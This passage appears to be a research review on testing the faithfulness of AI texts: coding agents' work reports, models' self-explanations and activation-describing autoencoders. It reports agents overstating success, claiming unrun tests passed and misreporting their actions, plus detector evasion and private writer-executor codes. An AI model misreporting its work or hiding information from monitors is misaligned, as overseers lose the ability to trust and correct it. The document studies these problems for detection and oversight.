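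A specification mostly states what a program should do, while a work report also makes claims about what the agent did. The table gives an example of each combination of sufficiency and faithfulness.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | "I raised the retry limit from 3 to 5. I haven't run the tests." | "I raised the retry limit from 3 to 5 and all tests pass." |
| Insufficient | "I changed the retry limit. I haven't run the tests." | "I made retries more reliable and all tests pass." |

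A reconstruction test can distinguish specific reports from vague ones (the rows) but can't detect whether a report is honest (the columns). Honesty may matter more to a developer deciding whether to accept the change. A developer who reads the vague but honest report at the bottom left at least knows to run the tests.

### How work reports go wrong

Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37% of work reports. They count a claim as unfaithful whenever the records fail to support it, so an unfaithful claim can turn out to be true. Even if the shop's tests would have passed, the agent reported something it hadn't checked.

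To find out what such claims look like, they collected cases from SWE-chat, a set of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They started from 1,221 passages that other researchers had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, and kept only cases where the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. This produced 395 claims, 339 of which they could classify into four categories.

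| Category | Share of classified claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after passing 225 tests, but it had pushed the work to the wrong repository. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one component for silent audio without a test that isolated it. |
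| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was already in a pull request, which had merged an hour before the fix existed. |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

Most of the agents had done real work but overstated what it achieved. One raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings, but the web page still requested 100 at a time. Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service and assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

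Overstated success probably makes up a smaller share of unfaithful claims in general than it does in this collection. The collection includes only cases where a user noticed the problem, and a feature that still doesn't work is easier to notice than a test that nobody ran. Only 13 of the 339 claims misreported whether or when the agent had done something, the kind of error in the retry report.

The 37% figure comes from a separate random sample of sessions, with one report from each, so it doesn't depend on users noticing anything. Of the 162 reports with an unfaithful claim, 100 had more than one. The true share in the sample may be higher, because some claims could not be judged faithful or unfaithful. All the sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so results may differ for company projects.

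Once a user challenged a claim, dealing with the problem took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These times leave out the pauses before the user's replies, so they understate how long the user was occupied. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. False reports didn't cause all of this trouble, since much of the extra activity went into finishing or repairing the software, which would have been necessary after an honest report too.

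### Checking reports against the records

Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, that compares a report with the records. GPT-6 Astra receives the report and the conversation and tool records that precede it. It picks out the checkable claims, looks for evidence on each and returns a verdict with excerpts. For the baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

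The researchers compared the two on 2,356 claims that they had been able to confirm or refute themselves. The counts below follow from their published precision and recall.

| | Unfaithful claims caught (of 484) | Faithful claims wrongly flagged (of 1,872) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 42 | 93.06% |
| Baseline | 289 | 78 | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision (the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful) with recall (the share of unfaithful claims caught). Macro-F1 averages the F1 for unfaithful claims with the F1 for faithful ones. The faithful claims were easier, so the detector's F1 for unfaithful claims alone was lower than its macro-F1, at 88.9%. It missed about one in eight unfaithful claims.

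Only FaithDetector caught a false claim that a list had "infinite scroll", when the user had to press a "Load more" button. In another case, it was too strict. An agent reported that installing some packages had created a particular file. FaithDetector flagged this because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards, although the installation had succeeded and normally creates it.

The comparison somewhat favours FaithDetector, because the baseline was not asked to check every claim, but any unfaithful claim it did not mention counted as a miss. The same team devised the categories, labelled the claims and built the detector, so the labels and the detector may share mistakes.

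A more basic limit is that some claims can't be checked from the records. The team could not classify 56 of the 395 disputed claims, even though the agents had admitted a problem, because the records didn't show what state the work was in. Some logs lacked the necessary code, images or information about the running program. The detector's evaluation excluded such claims, but anyone who uses the detector on new reports will encounter them.

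Matching human readers of the same records is also an easier standard than matching what happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) applied the harder standard to two benchmarks where software can check whether the agent completed its task. In tasks where only the agent could act, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of failed runs. Advani tried five model judges with five kinds of prompt, and none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from true ones on the first benchmark (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

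A simple detector based on word frequencies scored 0.83 there on tasks it hadn't seen. It had learned which words tend to appear in reports of false success, and didn't check whether any claim was true. An agent trained to avoid its alarms might only change its wording, and Yang and colleagues warn that training against FaithDetector could also teach agents to evade detection.

### What a rebuild can check

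A rebuild is a good test of claims about what the agent changed, because if the report names the wrong setting, the executor will change the wrong thing. A rebuild can also test claims about how to repeat a result. One agent in the SWE-chat cases explained a missing message by claiming that a tool never prints it in a trial run. The user refuted this with a trial run that printed the message.

Repeating a result shows that it can be obtained, but not that the first agent obtained it. If the fresh agent runs the shop's tests and they pass, the claim "all tests pass" was true, but the developer can learn only from the log whether the first agent ran them. The developer also needs records to verify claims about what the first agent saw, how many attempts it made or which version it checked.

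Overstated success falls between these cases because a rebuild exposes it only under some comparison rules. Another agent in the collection reported adding an explanatory pop-up in seven places, but in one of them it had added only supporting code. An executor working from that report would probably add all seven pop-ups. The report passes if the examiner compares the rebuild with what the developer wanted. Comparing it with the code the first agent delivered would reveal the missing pop-up, provided that a test covers it.

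An agent's plan is not a reliable record of what it did. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a plan, then carried out the task one action at a time. A program checked whether the actions matched every usable step of the plan in order, allowing extra actions in between. On three of the four benchmarks, agents kept to the plan in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark, and they rarely kept to long plans. Departing from a plan can be sensible when the agent learns something new. But if the agent then reports the plan as what it did, the report will be false, even if an executor could complete the task by following the report.

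Intentions are harder still, because a log may contain the agent's stated reason for a decision without showing that the reason had any influence.

### Testing explanations by prediction

Suppose the agent adds to its report: "I chose 5 because the payment server often recovers on the fourth try." The examiner can edit the server log so that the server always recovers on the second try, then run the agent again. If it still chooses 5, the stated reason is doubtful.

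Researchers call the general version of this test *simulatability*. The writer is a model that explains one of its own answers. The executor, usually called the predictor or simulator, reads the explanation and predicts what the model will answer. The target here is the model's behaviour, so a correct prediction is some evidence about the explanation's truth as well as its usefulness.

Early tests asked the predictor for the very answer that the model had just explained, and many explanations give that answer away. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, devised a correction. For each question, the gain is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. An explanation counts as leaking if the predictor can name the answer from the explanation alone, without the question. The adjusted score gives leaking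 and non-leaking explanations equal weight:

LAS = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 10 points, while the other 10 lower it by 20. The ordinary average gain is 7 points, but the adjusted score is −5.

The correction changed the ranking of explanations on a set of commonsense questions. The predictor was right 92% of the time with one model's explanations and 90% of the time with human ones, but the adjusted scores were −1.3 for the model and 14.7 for the people. About 85% of the human explanations leaked too, so leaking isn't a fault in itself.

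Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) avoided most of the problem in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* by having the predictor guess the model's answers to new questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", the predictor should expect it to answer that penguins can fly. GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

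On yes-or-no questions, people's inferences from the explanations matched the models' answers about 80% of the time. The researchers didn't measure how well people could predict the answers without the explanations, so there is no baseline to compare this figure with. Explanations that people rated as more convincing were no better for prediction, with a correlation of about 0.02.

### Do current models' explanations predict their behaviour?

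More recent tests subtract a floor, which is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make decisions about people described by a few features, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The predictor then predicted how the model would decide a similar case that differed in one or two features, once with the model's explanation and once without it. The score is the recovered share, meaning the gain in accuracy from the explanation as a percentage of the gap between the floor and 100%. The models scored between 11% and 37%, so the highest-scoring model's explanations removed about a third of the predictor's errors.

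The highest achievable score is below 100% because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. A predictor that always chose Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored only 77.8%. Qwen3-32B's explanations scored 35.6%, about 46% of that maximum.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, were worse than none because they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and wrote that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve, again killing the men.

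An explanation can also improve predictions without drawing on self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations improved predictions more in every model family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points out of a total improvement of roughly 30 to 36. Explanations from a model with no access to the original model's reasons therefore provided about nine tenths of the benefit.

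*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found something similar with questions about short passages. Reading a model's step-by-step reasoning raised exact predictions of its next answer by 18 to 24 points, while reading explanations written after the answer raised them by 3 to 4. But Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by 18, so much of the improvement came from information about the passage rather than about Llama.

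How much an explanation helps also depends on the predictor's ability. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), also by Hong and Roth, explanations helped both people and models predict a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. The average gain was about 30 points for the weaker model judge and 15 for the stronger one, which already predicted more answers correctly without explanations.

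For unusual behaviour, explanations may add nothing. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for surprising responses to mostly real user prompts and ran experiments to find their causes. For example, Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. The predictor had to judge whether an edit like this would change the behaviour. Explanations by the two models tested didn't help any of five predictors, some of them much stronger than those in the study by Mayne and colleagues. (Tools that read a model's internal activations didn't help either.)

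The two results are compatible. A model that predicts whether a patient has heart disease probably weighs the features in a fairly conventional way, so a plausible explanation is often roughly right. Karvonen and colleagues chose surprising behaviour, for which a plausible explanation is more likely to be wrong.

They also trained the models to give the kind of explanation their experiments had supported. The new explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often false. An examiner who used only a weak predictor would have concluded that the training worked.

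Training has worked better on narrower problems. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) planted hints in questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. It rewarded a model's reasoning if a predictor could tell from it whether the hint had changed the answer. The predictor's score rose by 35 points on planted hints but by only 2 on general variations of the questions. The improvement didn't extend to hints that argued against an answer rather than for one, so the models may have learned to report one kind of influence without becoming much better at explaining their answers.

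## Why a successful reconstruction does not show that a text is true

An examiner who doubts a work report can check it against the agent's log, but a description of what is happening inside a language model is much harder to check. As the model processes a text, each layer of its network produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token. These numbers influence what the model writes next, but nobody can tell what they mean just by looking at them.

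*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses a round trip to translate activations into English. A natural language autoencoder has two models, a writer that turns an activation into a few short paragraphs and an executor that turns the paragraphs back into an activation. The original activation is both the hidden context and the target. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the main training rewards the writer for a close match between the two activations, whether or not the claims in the paragraphs are true.

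### How the two models learn

The writer and the executor both start as copies of the model under study. The copies can't perform their tasks at first, because a model doesn't normally receive one of its own activations in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the writer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the executor to reconstruct the activations from the guesses.

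In the main training, the writer describes a batch of activations, and the executor rebuilds each activation from its description. Training then makes the writer more likely to produce the descriptions that led to close reconstructions, and adjusts the executor to rebuild more accurately. A penalty keeps the writer close to the style it learned in the first stage.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

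score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuild) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

The score measures how much of the error from always guessing the mean activation is removed by the rebuild. Guessing the mean scores 0, and a perfect rebuild scores 1. If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the rebuild gives 0.15, the score is 0.7. The first stage brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

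Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that this objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In early runs without the first stage, some writers began producing garbled text while the score rose. The researchers checked the finished systems for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the executor probably relied on the ordinary meaning of the text.

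Readable text can still be false. The descriptions contained many false claims about the passage the model was reading, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. When describing a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the writer named a specific chronicle that wasn't in the passage.

The researchers therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they check by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated but the answer had not. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested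 that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. A separate technique, which traces how internal features influence an answer, supported this.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement, is less careful. Its subtitle is "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

### Identifying a state and explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the round trip tests only whether a description picks out the right activation. Suppose a description includes the claims that apologetic words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" activate a state and that the model uses this state to soften bad news. Those two words may be all the executor needs to find the right region. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not lower the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is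 estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words moved the rebuilt activation.

A refund page could do the same thing by including a version number. If the executor could look up that version in the project's history, it would retrieve the accepted code and pass every test, even if the page was wrong about what the code does or why the developer wanted it.

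One objection is that claims about a state's role do affect the rebuild. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an experiment in which a model's instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions, the rebuilt activation changed enough to alter the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that a word raises the score by moving the rebuild closer to the target, and a false word can do that too.

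False explanations can score well, but that does not mean they usually do. If true claims tended to bring the rebuild closer, a high score would still be some evidence of truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a weak tendency of this kind. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true claims damaged the rebuild more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the passage also did more damage than deleting unrelated false claims. Naming the wrong Korean king, for example, still helps the executor find the region for Korean history. All the deleted claims described the passage, so the experiment provides no evidence of even a weak tendency for claims about what the model was thinking.

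### Swapping "increase" and "decrease"

The words can also change meaning without affecting the score. Denamganaï proves this for any writer and executor that change their use of words together.

Suppose the shop's program waits 10 seconds between attempts to reach the payment server, and the developer has asked for 15. In one pair, the writer and executor both use English normally. In a second pair, the writer swaps the words "increase" and "decrease" in everything it writes, and the executor swaps them back before starting work.

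| | Ordinary pair | Swapped pair |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Increase the wait by 5 seconds" | "Decrease the wait by 5 seconds" |
| Instruction the executor follows | Increase | Increase |
| Wait in the rebuilt program | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Hidden tests | All pass | All pass |
| Wait that a developer would expect from the text | 15 seconds | 5 seconds |

In general, let W be the writer, E the executor, and σ any one-to-one way of rewriting texts, with σ⁻¹ as the rule that undoes it. The new writer applies σ to everything W writes. The new executor applies σ⁻¹ and then does what E would have done. Reading from right to left, the new round trip is

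(E ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ W) = E ∘ W

The two rewriting steps cancel, so every target leads to the same rebuild as before, and any score that depends only on the targets and rebuilds is unchanged. The rewriting has to be one-to-one because the executor couldn't undo a rule that turned both words into "change".

An outside reader's success does depend on σ. A developer who gives the words in the swapped text their usual meanings will reach the same conclusions as someone who reads the original text with the meanings of the two words reversed. Denamganaï concludes that no reconstruction score, however high, guarantees that an outside reader will learn the truth from a text.

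The proof shows what is possible, but not what training usually produces. Denamganaï notes that, among real autoencoders, reconstruction scores and usefulness to readers may still be correlated. The first training stage and the style penalty also favour ordinary English. Swapped words pass the test only if both models change. If only the writer swapped them, a normal executor would set the wait to 5 seconds and fail.

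Private conventions do arise, at least in small experiments. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained pairs on stories and marketplace scenes generated from templates, so the truth of every claim was known. In all five runs with standard training, the pair developed false wording that the executor relied on. In one run, this wording was about a detail that came later in the text than the point where the activation was read, so the activation couldn't have contained it. The writer was apparently using that part of the sentence to pass on something else.

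### Recognizing the conversation without knowing what happened in it

Denamganaï also tested what outside readers can learn from the descriptions. He used publicly released autoencoders for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, and took one activation near the end of each of about 95 real conversations. For each conversation, a model wrote short true accounts of details such as the topic or the user's request. It then edited each account into up to eight competing versions by changing one or two claims, such as "trademark" to "copyright".

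Readers ranked the true account against alternatives in two tasks. The alternatives were accounts of other conversations in the identification task and the edited rivals in the discrimination task. The score is the share of alternatives that the reader ranks below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5.

A reader can sometimes spot the edited accounts without any evidence, so Denamganaï measured a floor by giving each reader the evidence from a different conversation. The gain is again a recovered share. With Qwen's descriptions, a model judge scored 0.615 in the discrimination task, and its floor was 0.563, so its gain was

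(0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563) = 12%

He also repeated the discrimination task using a paraphrase of the true account, because the rivals were edits of the original and a reader might otherwise succeed by recognizing its wording.

| Reader and evidence (Qwen) | Identification score | Discrimination gain | Discrimination gain, true account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the transcript | 0.970 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
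| Judge with the description | 0.857 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| The autoencoder's own executor with the description | 0.786 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma's executor with the description | 0.806 | 18.1% | 7.3% |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are not significantly different from zero, which suggests that the executors had mostly been matching wording. (Denamganaï used them as readers by having them turn the description and each account into activations and comparing the results.)

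In the identification task, readers of Qwen's descriptions or activations had gains of 58% to 74%, except for one small model that could hardly use the descriptions. The other readers could tell which conversation a description came from but could barely tell which account of that conversation was true. Gemma's descriptions were more informative, but the judge's discrimination gain was only about 25%.

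The transcript's result was near-perfect partly because the researcher had kept only rivals that another judge with the transcript could reject. A low gain doesn't prove that the descriptions were false. One activation may not contain every detail of a long conversation, and a simple classifier that read the activation directly did little better than the readers of the text.

A second experiment avoids that uncertainty. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion. The hint sometimes changed the model's answer and sometimes matched the answer it would have given anyway. The transcripts look alike in both cases, so Denamganaï ran each question without the hint to find out whether the hint had changed the answer.

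A classifier given the activation could partly distinguish the cases, scoring 0.72 to 0.87 depending on the model and the questions (0.5 is chance), so the activation contained information that the descriptions could have reported. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and no reader of the descriptions gained more than 8%. The descriptions all came from the position just before the answer, so one from another position might have mentioned the hint.

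### Better reconstruction, more invented detail

Further training can increase the number of unsupported claims in a text, even though true claims help the executor more. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. As reconstruction improved, readers became better at answering questions from the descriptions, but the descriptions also contained more unsupported claims and more writing faults. The correlation between the reconstruction score and an index of these two problems was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

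These figures show that a rising reconstruction score does not indicate rising accuracy. They don't prove that better reconstruction requires more invention, because two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither causes the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a flat rate in Claude models, which gives no reason to expect an improvement either.

In the descriptions from the four released autoencoders that Lek and colleagues tested, between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Readers could still use the descriptions to choose the true continuation of a passage from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One source gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. Its description correctly conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave three wrong names.

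A more extreme experiment changed the guesses used in the first training stage. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) started one autoencoder on entirely implausible claims. After the main training, 99.3% of its claims were still implausible, but according to Denamganaï's account of the study, it explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for the normal version. The judge of plausibility may have been very strict, since it rated only 7.6% of the normal version's claims plausible, down from 21% before the main training. The comparison between the two versions is therefore more informative than either percentage. The normal version made about ten times as many plausible claims but scored almost the same.

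Lek and colleagues tried to reduce invented content by changing the comparison rule. The usual rule scores the executor's single best guess, so it can give no credit for useful information. Suppose an activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability, and the description narrows this to "north or south". The average of north and south is zero, the same as the average of all four directions, so the best single guess doesn't improve. In their method, Flow-NLA, the executor receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to help remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from north or east, the executor can now use the description to tell that it came from north.

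With this rule, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, while usefulness to readers stayed similar. This is a useful improvement, but most claims were still unsupported or contradicted. The new rule gives credit for more kinds of information without checking whether the claims are true.

### Using an independent executor

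An executor that never trained with the writer can't have learned the private conventions the writer developed with its original executor. In the artificial scenes, Dingeto replaced the original executor with one that had never encountered the writer's texts. For details that the original pair had described in a private code, the share of claims that affected the rebuild fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. The new executor still relied on true claims, so the drop wasn't just due to poorer reading.

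Denamganaï's results show the limit of this remedy. Gemma's executor read Qwen's descriptions as well as Qwen's own executor did, so a private code can't explain why true and false accounts were so hard to tell apart. When the two executors read Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's had a 12-point advantage over Qwen's with the original wording, but not with the paraphrased accounts. Gemma may have used some private convention, but even its own executor was poor at telling true accounts from false ones.

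An independent executor is easy to arrange for specifications and handoff notes. It would expose an error such as "increase" swapped with "decrease", but not a false claim that "all tests pass".

### Deleting or flipping single claims

Changing one claim at a time shows which parts of a text affect the rebuild. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from descriptions by the released Qwen autoencoder, replaced each with a false alternative and measured the drop in the score:

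effect of a claim = score with the original text − score with that claim changed

Only about 2% of the claims had an effect above the chosen threshold. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the score also changed little under paraphrasing and fell sharply when Dingeto removed the content words, which suggests that it depends much more on a description's general subject than on its details.

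A claim's effect doesn't show whether it is true. The coded wording in the artificial scenes was false and had a large effect. Falsehoods can also be chosen to have little effect. In an experiment with a small language model, Dingeto replaced a true word in each description with the false one that kept the score highest. This reduced the usual penalty for a false word by about 87%.

The method is more useful for software, where a rebuild can fail a specific test. If the examiner changes "tries twice more" to "tries five times more" and the test that counts attempts fails, the rebuild depends on that sentence. If the examiner changes "all tests pass" to "two tests fail" and the program stays the same, the rebuild provides no evidence for the original claim. The examiner then knows to check claims like this one against the log.

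Šekrst and Geld suggest using separate fields for the words that identify an activation and the claims about its role, so that readers know which part the score supports. A handoff note could similarly separate instructions for the next agent from claims about what the first agent did. Those claims would need a source, such as a line in the log.

### Offering close false alternatives

Denamganaï's discrimination task addresses this problem by requiring a text to rule out specific falsehoods. Lek and colleagues use a similar test with pairs of source texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". If a description mentions only a loan between Alice and Bob, a reader can't tell who lent the book.

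The measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the reader answers correctly after reading the right description and the same probability after reading the description of the paired text. A value of 1.2 means that the right description makes a correct answer about three times as likely. The measure rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 before the main training to between 1.2 and 2.4 within the first few hundred updates, so these descriptions carried specific information as well as the general subject. The result looks better than Denamganaï's, perhaps because an activation can hold more of the detail of a short text than of a long conversation.

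Unlike a rebuild, this method can detect a false statement about the past. The examiner could give a reader the work report and two accounts, "the agent ran the tests" and "the agent never ran the tests", then check the reader's choice against the log. If the report contains a false "all tests pass", the reader will choose the wrong account. The examiner needs a log and must think of the right alternative, so the method works best for claims the examiner already knows to be important.

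Denamganaï also proposes training autoencoders to help a reader reject false accounts. That would reward accuracy more directly, but only for the kinds of falsehood in the training examples.

### Changing the system that the text describes

The strongest test of a claim about what something does is to change that thing and see whether the claim predicts the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The descriptions suggested that, by the end of that line, the model was already planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and edited related words to match, such as "carrot" to "cheese". The executor rebuilt one activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and they added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the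 couplet with "mouse" or "house".

This evidence comes from the model's behaviour, not from the score. It supports the claim that the model was planning its rhyme, but with a success rate of one half, the activation may not capture the whole plan. The experiment with rewards for even numbers is more open to interpretation. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" made the model choose odd numbers more often than a random change of the same kind did. Šekrst and Geld point out that the state could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or just a tendency to choose even numbers, because all three would respond in the same way. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

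Interventions are hardest to interpret for the claims that matter most to safety. Descriptions sometimes suggest that a model suspects it is being tested when its visible output gives no sign of this, and nobody can observe the suspicion directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote prompts to be more realistic and, in a separate test, strengthened or weakened the relevant internal signals. The number of descriptions suggesting suspicion generally changed in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that merely registers artificial wording would produce the same results.

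Software is much easier to intervene on. Suppose the refund page includes the claim that the label "failed" triggers an email to the customer. A rebuild can pass without testing this claim, because the executor only has to use "pending". The examiner can test it by setting the status to "failed" in a test copy of the shop and seeing whether an email goes out. An intervention can't establish what the developer asked for or what an agent did last week, so the examiner still has to check those claims against the conversation and the log.

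### Where the analogy with activations stops

A specification is less likely than a description of an activation to rely on a code shared between its writer and its reader, because the executor that reads it usually hasn't trained with the writer. This protection would weaken if developers trained a writer to maximize rebuild scores with one particular executor. If they trained both together, the relabelling proof would apply in full.

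The two tests also compare results differently. The distance between two activations gives partial credit for being close, so naming the wrong king from the right dynasty can help. A test of the refund program gives "failed" no credit for being close in meaning to "pending". If executors choose "pending" only when the page specifies it, a passing test is good evidence that the page states this requirement correctly. The autoencoder's overall score doesn't provide such evidence for any single claim.

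Handoff notes combine instructions with claims about what the writer found. Suppose a note warns that the payment server sometimes returns an undocumented error code. The next agent adds a few lines to handle that code, and all the tests pass. This doesn't show that the warning is true, because the tests would also pass if the server had never returned the code and the new lines never ran.
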